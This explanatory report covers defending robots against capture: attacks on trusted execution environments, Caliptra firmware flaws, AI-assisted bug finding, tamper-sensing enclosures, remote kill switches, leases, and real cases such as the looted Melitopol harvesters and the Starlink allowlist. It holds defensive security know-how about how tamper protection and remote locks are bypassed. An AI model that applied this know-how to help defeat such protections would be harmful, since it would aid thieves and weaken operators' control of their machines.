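The weakness comes from a compromise made to protect more memory. In these processors, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeats. Mixing in a number that changes with every write would prevent this, but the processor would then have to store and check all those numbers. Intel's first version of SGX did this and protected only about 128 megabytes, while a 6-gigabyte robot model is nearly 50 times as large.

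According to SecurityWeek, WireTap's researchers suggest several design changes, including ending deterministic encryption and using faster memory connections. Software can't add these to existing chips. By contrast, Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the Battering RAM team. SecurityWeek put the cost of BadRAM's equipment at $10.

None of the three teams attacked a robot. Many robot computers have memory soldered to the board, which makes its connection to the processor harder to reach than in a server, and putting the memory in the same package as the chip would make it harder still. But many robots don't run their main model inside a trusted execution environment at all, so a captor may face less protection than these researchers did. Some attacks on trusted execution environments also aren't physical. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft,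 a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from one through a side channel.

The essay notes that attestation can show what software a machine runs, but not who has the machine. Data centres use guards to keep machines under the operator's control. Intel has proposed a way for a data-centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, although the tools weren't available when the essay was published. A robot operator could sign a similar statement each night at the depot, but it wouldn't show where the robot went the next afternoon.

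The weights also become harder to keep secret as a fleet grows. If each robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy to a captor over its lifetime, the chance that at least one of 2,050 robots does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

### The Caliptra flaw

Caliptra is an open-source design for the part of a chip that holds its secret, checks the first software it runs and signs its attestation reports. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project for data-centre chips. Because the design is public, anyone can look for mistakes in it before or after a company builds it into a product.

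On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) announced that the company's Claude models had found new flaws in several important projects, including one in Caliptra. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the Caliptra flaw as CVE-2026-11835, which was already public. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), dates from 3 August.

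The flaw broke two of the six steps, secure boot and attestation. An attacker could get past secure boot by changing software after Caliptra had checked it but before it ran. Attestation would still report the approved version, so an operator who relied on those reports would have no warning. The general remedy for this kind of flaw is to copy the software somewhere nobody else can change it, then check and run that copy.

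The attacker first had to compromise other software inside the chip, and the project rated the severity medium, at 5.6 out of 10. The record lists versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's permanent start-up code as affected. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the project has fixed the flaw. But a correction to permanent code reaches only chips made afterwards, so chips that already contain the faulty code need some other protection.

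The security firm NCC Group (2023) audited an earlier version of Caliptra and found a high-risk flaw in its code for verifying software, along with several other flaws. Because the audit covered an earlier version, it may not have been able to detect the 2026 flaw. Still, Caliptra has an open design, expert reviewers and four very large sponsors, and it has now had at least two serious flaws in the same basic function. A small robot maker that designs its own secure boot in private will probably not do better.

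### When AI looks for the flaws

Anthropic also tested Claude on 21 known flaws in four widely used programs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a model reviewing only the source code found 11. When the researchers told it the rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. Models improved quickly. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

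Some of the new findings concern protections against someone who already has the device. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) includes a way past the lock screen of an Android phone, which is relevant because a locked phone in a stranger's hands is much like a captured robot. According to AI Beat's blog post *Five Days from First Bug to Root Shell*, two people with Claude's help took five days to get past a new hardware memory protection in Apple's computers, and Apple has credited them in its security notes.

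It isn't obvious whether this helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose a robot's software has *N* flaws, and that the maker's AI and the attacker's AI each find any given flaw with probability *a*, independently. The attacker will then find, on average,

*Na*(1 − *a*)

flaws that the maker missed. With 20 flaws, this is about 1 when *a* is 0.05, 5 when *a* is 0.5, and 1.8 when *a* is 0.9. Better tools at first help the attacker and later help the maker.

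The maker's and an attacker's searches for flaws aren't really independent, which helps the maker. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found the same 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source start-up code that most servers use. If similar tools tend to find the same flaws, a maker who searches first leaves fewer for an attacker to find.

A flaw also has to be fixed on each machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found the flaw in May and Google's researchers used it to get past secure boot in laboratory tests. The EDK II project adopted a fix on 15 October, and one large server maker had its first corrected versions in mid-November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

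A software update never reaches a robot that a captor keeps offline. The captor can use each new generation of AI to search the same unchanged software for flaws, and the maker's later discoveries don't reduce the number left to find. In the example, the captor finds *Na* flaws, a number that rises from 1 to 10 to 18 as the tools improve. A maker should therefore do its most thorough search before the first robot leaves the factory, especially in the code it can't change afterwards.

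### What armies protect

Armed forces have been planning for the capture of their equipment longer than robot makers have. US Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E (2015) sets the department's policy on anti-tamper, which it treats as engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical technology in US weapons. Delay is a realistic aim. If an enemy needs five years to understand a captured radar and the radar's replacement arrives in four, the protection has worked.

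A programme manager first identifies the few components or pieces of software whose loss would help an enemy most, then protects those. A robot maker could do the same, and might put only the weights and the fleet's keys in a sensing enclosure.

In a 2004 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, described some anti-tamper methods, including encrypted software and protective coatings on circuits. GAO also found that programme managers tended to see anti-tamper as an extra requirement that threatened their budgets and schedules. In 2008 it reported that the Defense Department still lacked common direction on how to apply its anti-tamper policy. Adding a sealed enclosure to a finished robot would cause similar budget and schedule problems, because the enclosure affects cooling, weight and repair.

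The public can't tell how well military protection works, because the details are secret and an enemy who defeats it has good reason to keep quiet. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed what it said were copies. That shows a captor can imitate a drone's shape, which tamper-resistant chips can't protect, but it doesn't show what Iran got from the computers. Much military equipment has weaker protection. For example, the AI computer in the Molniya drone that Ukraine examined in 2026 wasn't encrypted.

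### Borrowing from AI chips

Researchers in AI governance have proposed tamper-proof chips as a way for governments to check how the owners of large data centres use AI chips, for instance under a treaty or as a condition of export.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to an AI chip and putting both in a secure enclosure to stop the owner from tampering with them. The processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and could enforce agreed rules. Its design would be open to inspection so that rival countries could trust it.

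A robot could use the same arrangement, with a small, simple processor between the AI computer and the motor controllers. The controllers would accept commands only from this processor, which would pass them on only while the approved software was running within its limits. The processor would be easier to check than the AI computer because it would do much less.

These are still proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that the protection needed depends on how hostile the chip's owner is. Inspectors can visit a data centre and look for broken seals, so an owner who wants to stay on good terms with them has a reason not to tamper with the chips. A thief who has stolen a robot doesn't expect an inspection, so the robot needs stronger and less proven protection, even though a robot costs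 far less than a rack of AI chips.

### Potholes, frost and flat batteries

Bank security modules sit still in cool, dry rooms, but a pavement robot bumps over kerbs all day. The vibration can crack a fine wire mesh or loosen a connector, which produces much the same signal in the sensing circuit as an attack.

Heat is a problem because a sealed enclosure holds it in. A computer's temperature above the surrounding air is roughly

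Δ*T* = *PR*

where *P* is its power in watts and *R* is how strongly its case resists the flow of heat, in degrees per watt. A 100-watt computer with an *R* of 0.3 runs 30 degrees hotter than the air. If the enclosure raises *R* to 0.5, it runs 50 degrees hotter and reaches 85 °C on a 35-degree day. The maker could choose a slower computer or a larger metal case, but both make the robot worse at its job.

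Some types of memory keep their contents longer after losing power when they are very cold, so a high-security module may treat unusual cold as a sign of tampering. A robot parked outdoors in a Finnish winter could trigger this response without anyone tampering with it. The maker can widen the permitted temperature range, but then has to show that erasure still works at the lowest permitted temperature.

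The sensors also need power when the robot is off. A 225 milliamp-hour coin cell supplying 10 microamps lasts about two and a half years, and less in the cold. When it runs out, a well-designed module erases its keys, because it can't distinguish a dead battery from a removed one. A robot left too long in a warehouse would then fail to start.

Vincent Immler and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2018. In their design, B-TREPID, the envelope works as a PUF, and the module computes its key from tiny variations in the envelope's electrical properties. The module needs no battery while it is off, because drilling through the envelope changes those variations and leaves the module unable to compute the key. But wear and temperature also change the envelope's electrical properties, so the module has to correct for small changes without also correcting for damage from an attack. A robot's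 vibration would make that harder.

### How often would a working robot erase itself?

Tampering is so rare that even a good sensor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose an operator has 2,000 robots, and each sensor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, for example when the robot hits a kerb. The fleet would then have 73 false alarms a year. If someone tampers with a robot once in a million robot-days and the sensor catches 95 per cent of these cases, there would be about 0.7 genuine alarms a year. Roughly 99 per cent of the robots erased after an alarm would not have been tampered with.

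Requiring two sensors to agree would cut false alarms to less than one in a hundred years if the sensors failed independently, and would still catch about 90 per cent of real attacks. In practice, two vibration sensors wouldn't be independent, because the same pothole can shake both, so it would be better to pair a vibration sensor with a light sensor inside the case.

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what the robot erases. If erasure ruins a $3,000 computer, 73 false alarms a year cost $219,000. If the depot can instead inspect the robot and load a new key, and each collection costs $200, the same alarms cost $14,600. The maker can also match the response to the evidence. A hard knock might only make the robot report to the operator, while a cut in the mesh erases the key at once.

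Erasure must not make a humanoid fall or leave a delivery robot stopped in the middle of a crossing. The maker can keep braking and balance in separate software that contains no valuable secrets, so the robot can still stop safely after losing its main model. This leaves the captor with a little more working software, but that is usually an acceptable tradeoff.

### Letting the repairer in

A robot with wheels and joints needs repairs more often than a bank's security module does. The simplest design puts only the computer and its memory inside the tamper-sensing enclosure. A repairer can then replace a motor, camera or battery without triggering the tamper response, and send the sealed computer back to the maker if it fails.

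If someone has to open the computer or use its service port, the maker can issue a signed permission, which should name one robot and expire soon. A second Caliptra flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), was that Caliptra didn't check whether a permission to unlock a chip's diagnostic functions belonged to that chip. Someone with access to the signing service could therefore have used one chip's permission on another. The severity was rated only 1.8 out of 10 because few people have that access, but an insider in a robot company's repair department might.

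An independent repair shop would need the same permissions, and a maker could withhold them to keep the repair business for itself. If the maker went bankrupt, nobody could load a new key after a false alarm unless the maker had left a recovery key with someone else.

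## How well do remote kill switches work?

A remote kill switch can stop a captor who only wants to drive a robot around and may not need the secrets inside its sealed enclosure. It works best on machines that depend on a server or network the captor doesn't control, and worst against people who keep a machine offline or want it for parts. Remote locks have also disabled machines whose owners were entitled to use them.

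### Four designs

| Design | How it works | What happens if the robot is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The operator sends a message that tells the robot to stop | The robot keeps running, at least until it reconnects |
| Activation lock | The maker's server must approve anyone who resets the robot and sets it up as their own | Nobody can complete the set-up, but a robot that nobody has reset keeps running |
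| Allowlist | A network serves only the devices on a list | The robot has already lost the network, but keeps any ability that doesn't need it |
| Lease | The robot must get a new permission from a server before the old one expires | The robot runs until the lease expires, then stops |

A stop command needs a digital signature, or anyone could send one. It should also name a single robot and, like an attestation request, include a new number each time so that an old command can't be replayed.

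A stop command can't reach a robot whose link is down, so a captor may be able to keep using it. A lease, which lets the robot run only while its authorization is renewed remotely, can also shut down an honest operator's robot when the network fails. No setting avoids both errors, because a robot with no signal usually can't tell whether it has been captured or has just lost its connection.

### How long should a lease last?

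A lease can be a very short message containing the robot's serial number, an expiry time and the server's signature. Suppose it lasts *L* hours and the robot renews it every *r* hours. When a captor cuts the link, the last renewal was between 0 and *r* hours ago, so the robot will run for another

*L* − *r* to *L* hours

If a robot has a 24-hour lease that is renewed hourly, it can keep running for 23 to 24 hours after capture once renewals are cut off. The same limit applies to robots that haven't been captured when the network fails. The first robots stop after 23 hours, and the whole fleet has stopped after 24.

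A shorter lease stops captured robots sooner but makes it more likely that an outage will stop the fleet. The yearly cost is roughly

*Fs* + *khL*

where *F* is the number of outages a year that outlast the lease, *s* is the cost of stopping the fleet, *k* is the number of robots captured each year, and *h* is the harm that each one does per hour. Suppose a fleet stop costs $200,000 and captors take five robots a year. The operator has four outages a year that last more than an hour, one every five years that lasts more than a day, and none that last a week. The table uses these invented figures.

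| Lease | Renewal | A captured robot runs for | Yearly cost at $500 of harm an hour | Yearly cost at $10,000 of harm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 5 minutes | 55 to 60 minutes | $802,500 | $850,000 |
| 24 hours | Hourly | 23 to 24 hours | $100,000 | $1.24 million |
| 1 week | Hourly | 167 to 168 hours | $420,000 | $8.4 million |

A day is the best of the three for a fairly harmless robot, and an hour is the best for a dangerous one.

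Harm doesn't really build up at a steady rate, though. Someone who wants a delivery robot for a single crime might need it for only twenty minutes, and at 11 miles per hour it can travel far within a one-hour lease. Someone who wants to keep or sell the robot loses nearly all its value whether it stops after an hour or a week. A lease is much better at preventing long-term use than one quick misuse.

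If the lease also controls the key that decrypts the model, it can interrupt slow attacks on the weights. The attack in BarraCUDA required ten days of measurements on a running chip, so even a one-week lease would have expired before it finished.

If a captured robot stays connected, the server keeps renewing its lease until somebody reports it missing, so the lease doesn't stop it before then. If a depot counts its robots once a night, staff may take a day to notice a loss. The operator can then refuse the next renewal, but should also send a stop command, which could stop the robot a day sooner. This all assumes that the captor can't alter the robot's clock or lease check, which tamper-resistant hardware is meant to prevent.

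### Tractors, terminals and telephones

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a farm machinery dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister. GPS units on the machines showed that some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, which cost $300,000 each, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

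The account comes mainly from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but it has some support. The German broadcaster DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also looted, confirmed a remote lock in comments on the Ukrainian dealer's Facebook posts.

The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least at first, but didn't lead to the machines' return. The contact told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. There seems to be no public account of whether the consultants succeeded. The contact also said the thieves could still make money by selling the harvesters for parts. If the parts sold for a fifth of a harvester's price, they would bring in $60,000, and the soldiers had paid only for transport.

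Ukraine used an allowlist in 2026 to stop Russian forces from using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink was never officially sold in Russia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes reports from 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals obtained through third countries under the names of front men. By the end of 2025, they were attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

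SpaceX couldn't switch off Starlink in Ukraine because Ukrainian troops depended on it too, as The Washington Times (2026) notes. Russia reportedly had thousands of terminals, and blocking them individually would have meant identifying each one. An allowlist instead requires legitimate users to register their terminals. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution under which only verified and registered terminals would keep working.

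Russian troops complained of mass disruptions on 5 February, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many directions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Russian complaints support his account. In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War also judged that the Starlink block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

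Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they hadn't registered their terminals in time. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials were updating the list once a day and working on real-time verification. If removals follow the same daily schedule, a captured terminal could keep working for up to a day after its loss is reported.

The allowlist worked because these drones needed a pilot to control them over the link. It couldn't have stopped the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia that July, which had no antennas for communicating with an operator. An operator gains less by cutting off a robot's network connection when the robot can do more by itself.

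Activation locks have been used longest on phones. Apple added one to the iPhone in September 2013. In early 2015, officials said that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the twelve months after the lock was introduced, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. These are before-and-after counts, so they are weaker evidence than the Dutch study of car immobilisers. Locks also haven't ended phone theft. London police recorded roughly 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, when nearly every new smartphone had one. Thieves can still sell the screen, camera and other parts of a locked phone, and they can do the same with the parts of a locked robot.

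### The armed robot dog

In February 2021 the Brooklyn art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot for which it had paid $75,000, and invited strangers to control the robot over the internet. Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* reports that Boston Dynamics objected to the gun and that MSCHF's members suspected the company could shut the robot down.

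MSCHF's website claimed that every Spot had a "backdoor override", according to The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog*. Michael Perry, a Boston Dynamics vice-president, told Digital Trends that the company could not switch a robot off instantly but could revoke its licence if the owner used it illegally or harmfully. The robot would then stop connecting to the company's server for periodic updates, and Perry said it "won't be active anymore". In 2020 he had described a similar penalty, reported by NDTV, in which the company declines to renew a licence and the robot eventually deactivates.

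Perry said it was unclear whether MSCHF's paintball project broke Boston Dynamics' terms. Spot malfunctioned at the end of the event, according to *Is Spot a good dog?* in The Conversation. There seems to be no public evidence that Boston Dynamics caused the failure, though MSCHF had told its audience in advance to blame the company if Spot failed.

The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* lets the company disable some or all of a robot's functions if a customer intentionally uses it as a weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. The customer's software licence also ends immediately. The same penalties apply to unstructured use in a home, and to customers who buy at an academic discount and then use the robot for non-academic purposes.

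Disabling an armed robot might prevent an injury, but misuse of a discount is a billing dispute that the company could settle with an invoice. Matt Rayfield of MSCHF objected to the arrangement because the group had bought its robot outright. Under the current terms, the buyer owns the hardware but only licenses the software, and the hardware can't do much without the software.

### Locks that hit the wrong target

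An engineer named Harishankar noticed that his iLife A11 robot vacuum was constantly sending data to its maker without his consent. He blocked the data collection but still let the vacuum receive updates. It worked for a while, then would no longer turn on. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that he traced the failure to a remote kill command and later got the vacuum running again without the maker's servers.

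80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* reports Harishankar's claim that the company disabled his vacuum, either by hand or with an automated script. He also found that vacuums from several other brands use the same underlying hardware, though this doesn't show that their makers disable them. If his account is right, the company used the kill switch to punish an owner for protecting his privacy, and it failed to stop him, though it would probably have stopped a thief without his skills.

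In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia found that their cars wouldn't start or that the engines shut down. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that the cars had lost contact with a factory-installed satellite security system. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the system treated the lost connection as an attempted theft. In effect, a car with such a system has permission to run that expires almost as soon as it loses contact.

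It is less clear why the cars lost their connection. SQ Magazine reports that Porsche denied responsibility and blamed a system specific to Russia. Some people suspected a cyberattack, but The Truth About Cars' *Russian Porsches Have Stopped Working, Digital Security Vulnerabilities Faulted* found no confirmation. Whatever the cause, the alarm could have been designed to require a second sign of theft, such as movement without the owner's key, before stopping a car.

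### When robotaxis stop together

Outages that strand robotaxis show what could happen if an operator or a hacker stopped a whole fleet at once.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. Police blamed a system failure and said nobody was hurt. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and says the suspected failure triggered safety stops. The Republic reports that some passengers got out by themselves, but others were afraid to because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

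Four weeks later, Chinese regulators had suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, and Baidu still hadn't commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). An operator that carelessly stops its whole fleet could therefore lose permission to operate as well as a night's income.

Waymo's robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco the previous December, during a power cut that also disrupted mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies were late, and the waiting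 cars added to the congestion.

Any kill switch that requires human approval to restart a robot could create a queue. If staff can approve 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, 600 robots will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. An operator could avoid this by letting robots restart automatically after a short outage and reserving human review for suspicious cases.

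### An emergency stop without a password

Outsiders can also use a robot's remote stop against its operators. On 27 July 2026, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot, and INCIBE rated all three as high severity.

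The first flaw was a missing login, which let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network watch its cameras, control its movements and send it commands, including the emergency stop. The second let an outsider with a modified app join a session without the legitimate operator noticing. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An outsider could therefore shut down a robot while its operator needed it, or take control of the robot and prevent the operator from stopping it.

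INCIBE reported no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported no known fix on 4 December. INCIBE's earlier advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), covered three other flaws in an older version, one of them critical.

Requiring a login for every emergency stop would create a different danger, because somebody whose hand is caught in a joint has no time to type a password. The red button on the robot should work without a login, but the robot should verify the sender of any stop command it receives by radio. Restarting should always require a login, because an outsider who can start and steer a robot is much more dangerous than one who can only stop it, though an unwanted stop is sometimes hazardous too.

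### How to stop without hurting anyone

Cutting the power makes a conveyor belt safe, but not a balancing humanoid, which would fall over. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three types of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterwards.

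Walking robots can fall even with the power on. Boston Dynamics warns in its terms that Spot may fall from time to time, and doesn't count such falls as defects. When stopped remotely, a walking robot should usually move away from stairs and lower itself to the ground before cutting the power. This is a category 1 stop.

A drone that loses power falls. Ignoring air resistance, its speed when it hits the ground is

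*v* = √(2*gh*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height. From 30 metres, that is about 24 metres per second, or 87 kilometres per hour. A drone should therefore land before it shuts down, preferably at a site that its operator chose in advance. It can also refuse to take off unless its lease will outlast its battery, so that the lease never expires in the air.

A robot arm holding something heavy needs brakes that engage when the power fails, so that it doesn't drop the load. If it is lifting a person, it should finish lowering them before it stops. A delivery robot should finish crossing the road, and a robotaxi should leave the traffic lane. In Wuhan, some cars stopped where they were, which was one of the worst places they could have stopped.

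A safe stop takes time that a captor could use, so the maker has to limit what the robot can do during that time. A pavement robot might have two minutes to find a place to park, moving at no more than 3 miles per hour, which would let it travel about 160 metres at most. The stopping routine belongs in the separate software for braking and balance.

Leases make safe stopping easier than stop commands do, because a lease's expiry time is set in advance. A stop command can arrive at any moment, so the robot always needs somewhere safe to go. If a lease has an hour left and has not been renewed, the robot can finish its delivery and drive to the depot. After a long outage, an operator would then find most of the untampered robots parked there.

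Stopping a fleet also takes coordination. Smart Cities Dive reported that during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An operator may need to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

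Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that if robotaxis respond badly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they could handle an earthquake (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A remote kill switch should require similar proof. An operator could test it on ten robots in a closed area, then on a hundred, before relying on it in a city.

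### Who should hold the switch?

The owner has the clearest claim to a switch that protects against theft, because the owner loses the robot and is usually the first to know it is missing. Makers want their own switch for robots whose owners misuse them. The police might want one for a robot chasing someone down a street. Each additional party with a switch makes it more likely that someone can stop a dangerous robot in time, but also that someone will abuse the power or lose the key.

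Opponents of maker-held switches argue that makers will use them to protect their business. DW connects the Melitopol lock to the dispute over farmers' right to repair their machines, in which critics accuse John Deere of monopolising repairs. Some critics argue that a maker who can disable a stolen tractor can disable any tractor for any reason. Software makers reply that the restrictions keep hackers out and protect users' data. Both arguments have some force, and the iLife case suggests that abuse happens in practice. A contract could let the maker use the switch against violence and theft but leave disputes over payment, repairs and data to the courts.

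Governments can also put pressure on whoever controls the switch. Ukraine's allowlist needed SpaceX's cooperation, so a private company helped decide which army could use its network. That helped Ukraine, but a country that buys its robots abroad might reasonably worry that the maker's government would order them disabled during a crisis.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone has used a kill switch. In 2024 the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck that carried a machine gun, according to Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024). Tesla hadn't commented, and the truck may have broken down. It is also unclear whether MSCHF's Spot was stopped remotely or had a fault. If every stop command were signed and the robot kept a copy that its owner could read, the owner could tell a remote stop from a fault,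 and the maker could answer a false accusation.

For a fleet-wide stop, an operator can divide the power among several people. Suppose three people each hold a key, and the command needs any two of them. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of misuse in a year, and the three are independent, the chance that two are misused in the same year is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single key. In a real emergency, if each person is available 95 per cent of the time, at least two will be available 99.3 per cent of the time. This arrangement is therefore both safer and more reliable than a single holder. But the three won't be independent if they work for the same company or live under the same government, which could order all of them to act. Stopping one stolen delivery robot is less serious, and a single supervisor should be able to do it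 without waking two colleagues.

A lease also makes a maker's bankruptcy more damaging. If nobody renews the leases, every robot stops when its lease runs out, including those whose owners have paid in full. The maker could deposit a permanent lease for each robot with an independent party, which would release it if the company failed. The release could exclude robots already reported stolen.

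## Which defence suits which robot, and what does the law require?

No single defence stops a captor from copying the weights, removing the safety limits and putting the robot to another use. The table rates four defences against these aims, based on judgement rather than tests. It assumes the captor has weeks to work and can cut the robot's radio link.

| Captor's aim | Tamper-resistant hardware | Remote disabling | Weights kept off the robot | Mechanical limits |
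|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Delays it, even offline. Seals only reveal an opening, and only if the robot comes back. | A lease that controls the model's key delays slow attacks, even offline. A stop command needs a connection. | Prevents it, even offline. | No effect |
| Removing safety limits | Delays changes to software, even offline. Attestation only reveals them, and needs a connection. | A lease delays use of the altered robot, even offline, if the lease check still works. A stop command needs a connection. | Prevents retraining of the cloud model, even offline. Doesn't protect limits that run on the robot. | Delays it, even offline, because the captor has to rebuild each robot. |
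| Repurposing | Delays use of the robot's own computer, even offline. Doesn't protect the motors and frame. | A lease prevents long-term use of the original electronics, even offline, but not one quick misuse. A stop command needs a connection. | Prevents offline use of the main model. Doesn't protect the body. | Delays uses that need more force or speed, even offline. Doesn't affect gentle misuse. |

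Keeping the weights off the robot is the only defence here that prevents a captor from copying them, though the captor may still be able to imitate the model by querying it through the robot's account.

Some defences depend on others. A lease needs secure boot and a protected clock, and sealed hardware needs a lease to stop a thief from using the robot as it is. Mechanical limits work without a lease or sealed hardware, so they are worth having on any robot that can do its job with them.

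The mixes recommended below for four machines are also judgements, and the costs in the examples are invented.

### A pavement delivery robot

Thieves and vandals are the people most likely to capture a pavement robot, and its operator already pays for a mobile connection, so a one-day lease backed by a stop command is good value. The driving model should stay on the robot, which must still detect traffic if it loses its signal halfway across a road. The maker can encrypt the model with a different key for each robot and put only the computer in a tamper-sensing case.

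A lower top speed would help too. Gears that limited the robot to 6 miles per hour instead of 11 would cut its energy in a collision by about 70 per cent, but a trip at top speed would take nearly twice as long.

The sealed computer makes repairs more expensive. If 2 per cent of the computers in a fleet of 2,050 fail each year, and the operator has to replace a $3,000 sealed unit instead of a $300 circuit board, the extra cost is about $111,000 a year, or $54 per robot. An operator with its own depots can probably afford that. The lease makes the fleet less reliable during long network failures. Tracking the robot barely reduces customers' privacy, since the operator already has their addresses.

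### A home humanoid

The captor of a home humanoid is often its owner, who may have good reasons to open it, and the people it could hurt live in the same house. The first defence should therefore be physical design, with a light body, soft surfaces, and arms no stronger than the housework requires. A small separate controller should enforce the other limits on speed and force, and reject any change the maker hasn't signed.

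The model should run on the robot, mainly for privacy. A humanoid that sent video from one camera to a data centre at 4 megabits per second for eight hours a day would upload about 14 gigabytes of footage of the family daily. But running the model on the robot gives the owner years to attack the encrypted weights. The maker should therefore install a model whose theft it could tolerate, and keep its most valuable one in the data centre for difficult requests that the owner agrees to send.

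The maker shouldn't hold a kill switch for this robot. An activation lock that the owner controls would make a stolen humanoid hard to resell, without letting the maker disable it during a dispute. The maker could also let owners install their own software if they give up the maker's model. The robot would then erase the key to the model's weights, while the separate controller kept enforcing the speed and force limits. Many Android phones similarly erase the user's data when the owner unlocks the start-up software.

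This robot would keep working when the internet fails or the maker goes bankrupt. But independent repairers would need a signed permission to replace the controller, and its weak arms couldn't help someone out of a chair. The maker also couldn't stop an owner who used the robot to frighten somebody, as in the Cologne case, so the police would still have to handle that.

### A factory robot

A factory already has walls and a gate, so insiders are a bigger concern than thieves. Many factory jobs need strong, fast arms, which rules out low mechanical limits on force and speed. Hard-wired safeguards around the arm, such as a fence gate that cuts the power when someone opens it, can provide much of the same protection.

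In a factory, the weights can stay on a server in a locked room. A fixed arm can reach the server by cable, which is more reliable than a radio link. Tamper evidence is more useful in a factory than on the street, because an insider who tampers with a robot leaves it in place. The factory can check numbered seals and regularly compare each robot's software with a reference copy, as the FBI recommends for cash machines.

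A remote kill switch would probably cost more than it saved. If thieves took one $50,000 arm every 20 years, a perfect switch would save at most $2,500 a year. If stopping the production line cost $20,000 an hour, a three-hour false stop would cost $60,000, so the switch would lose money by causing more than one in 24 years.

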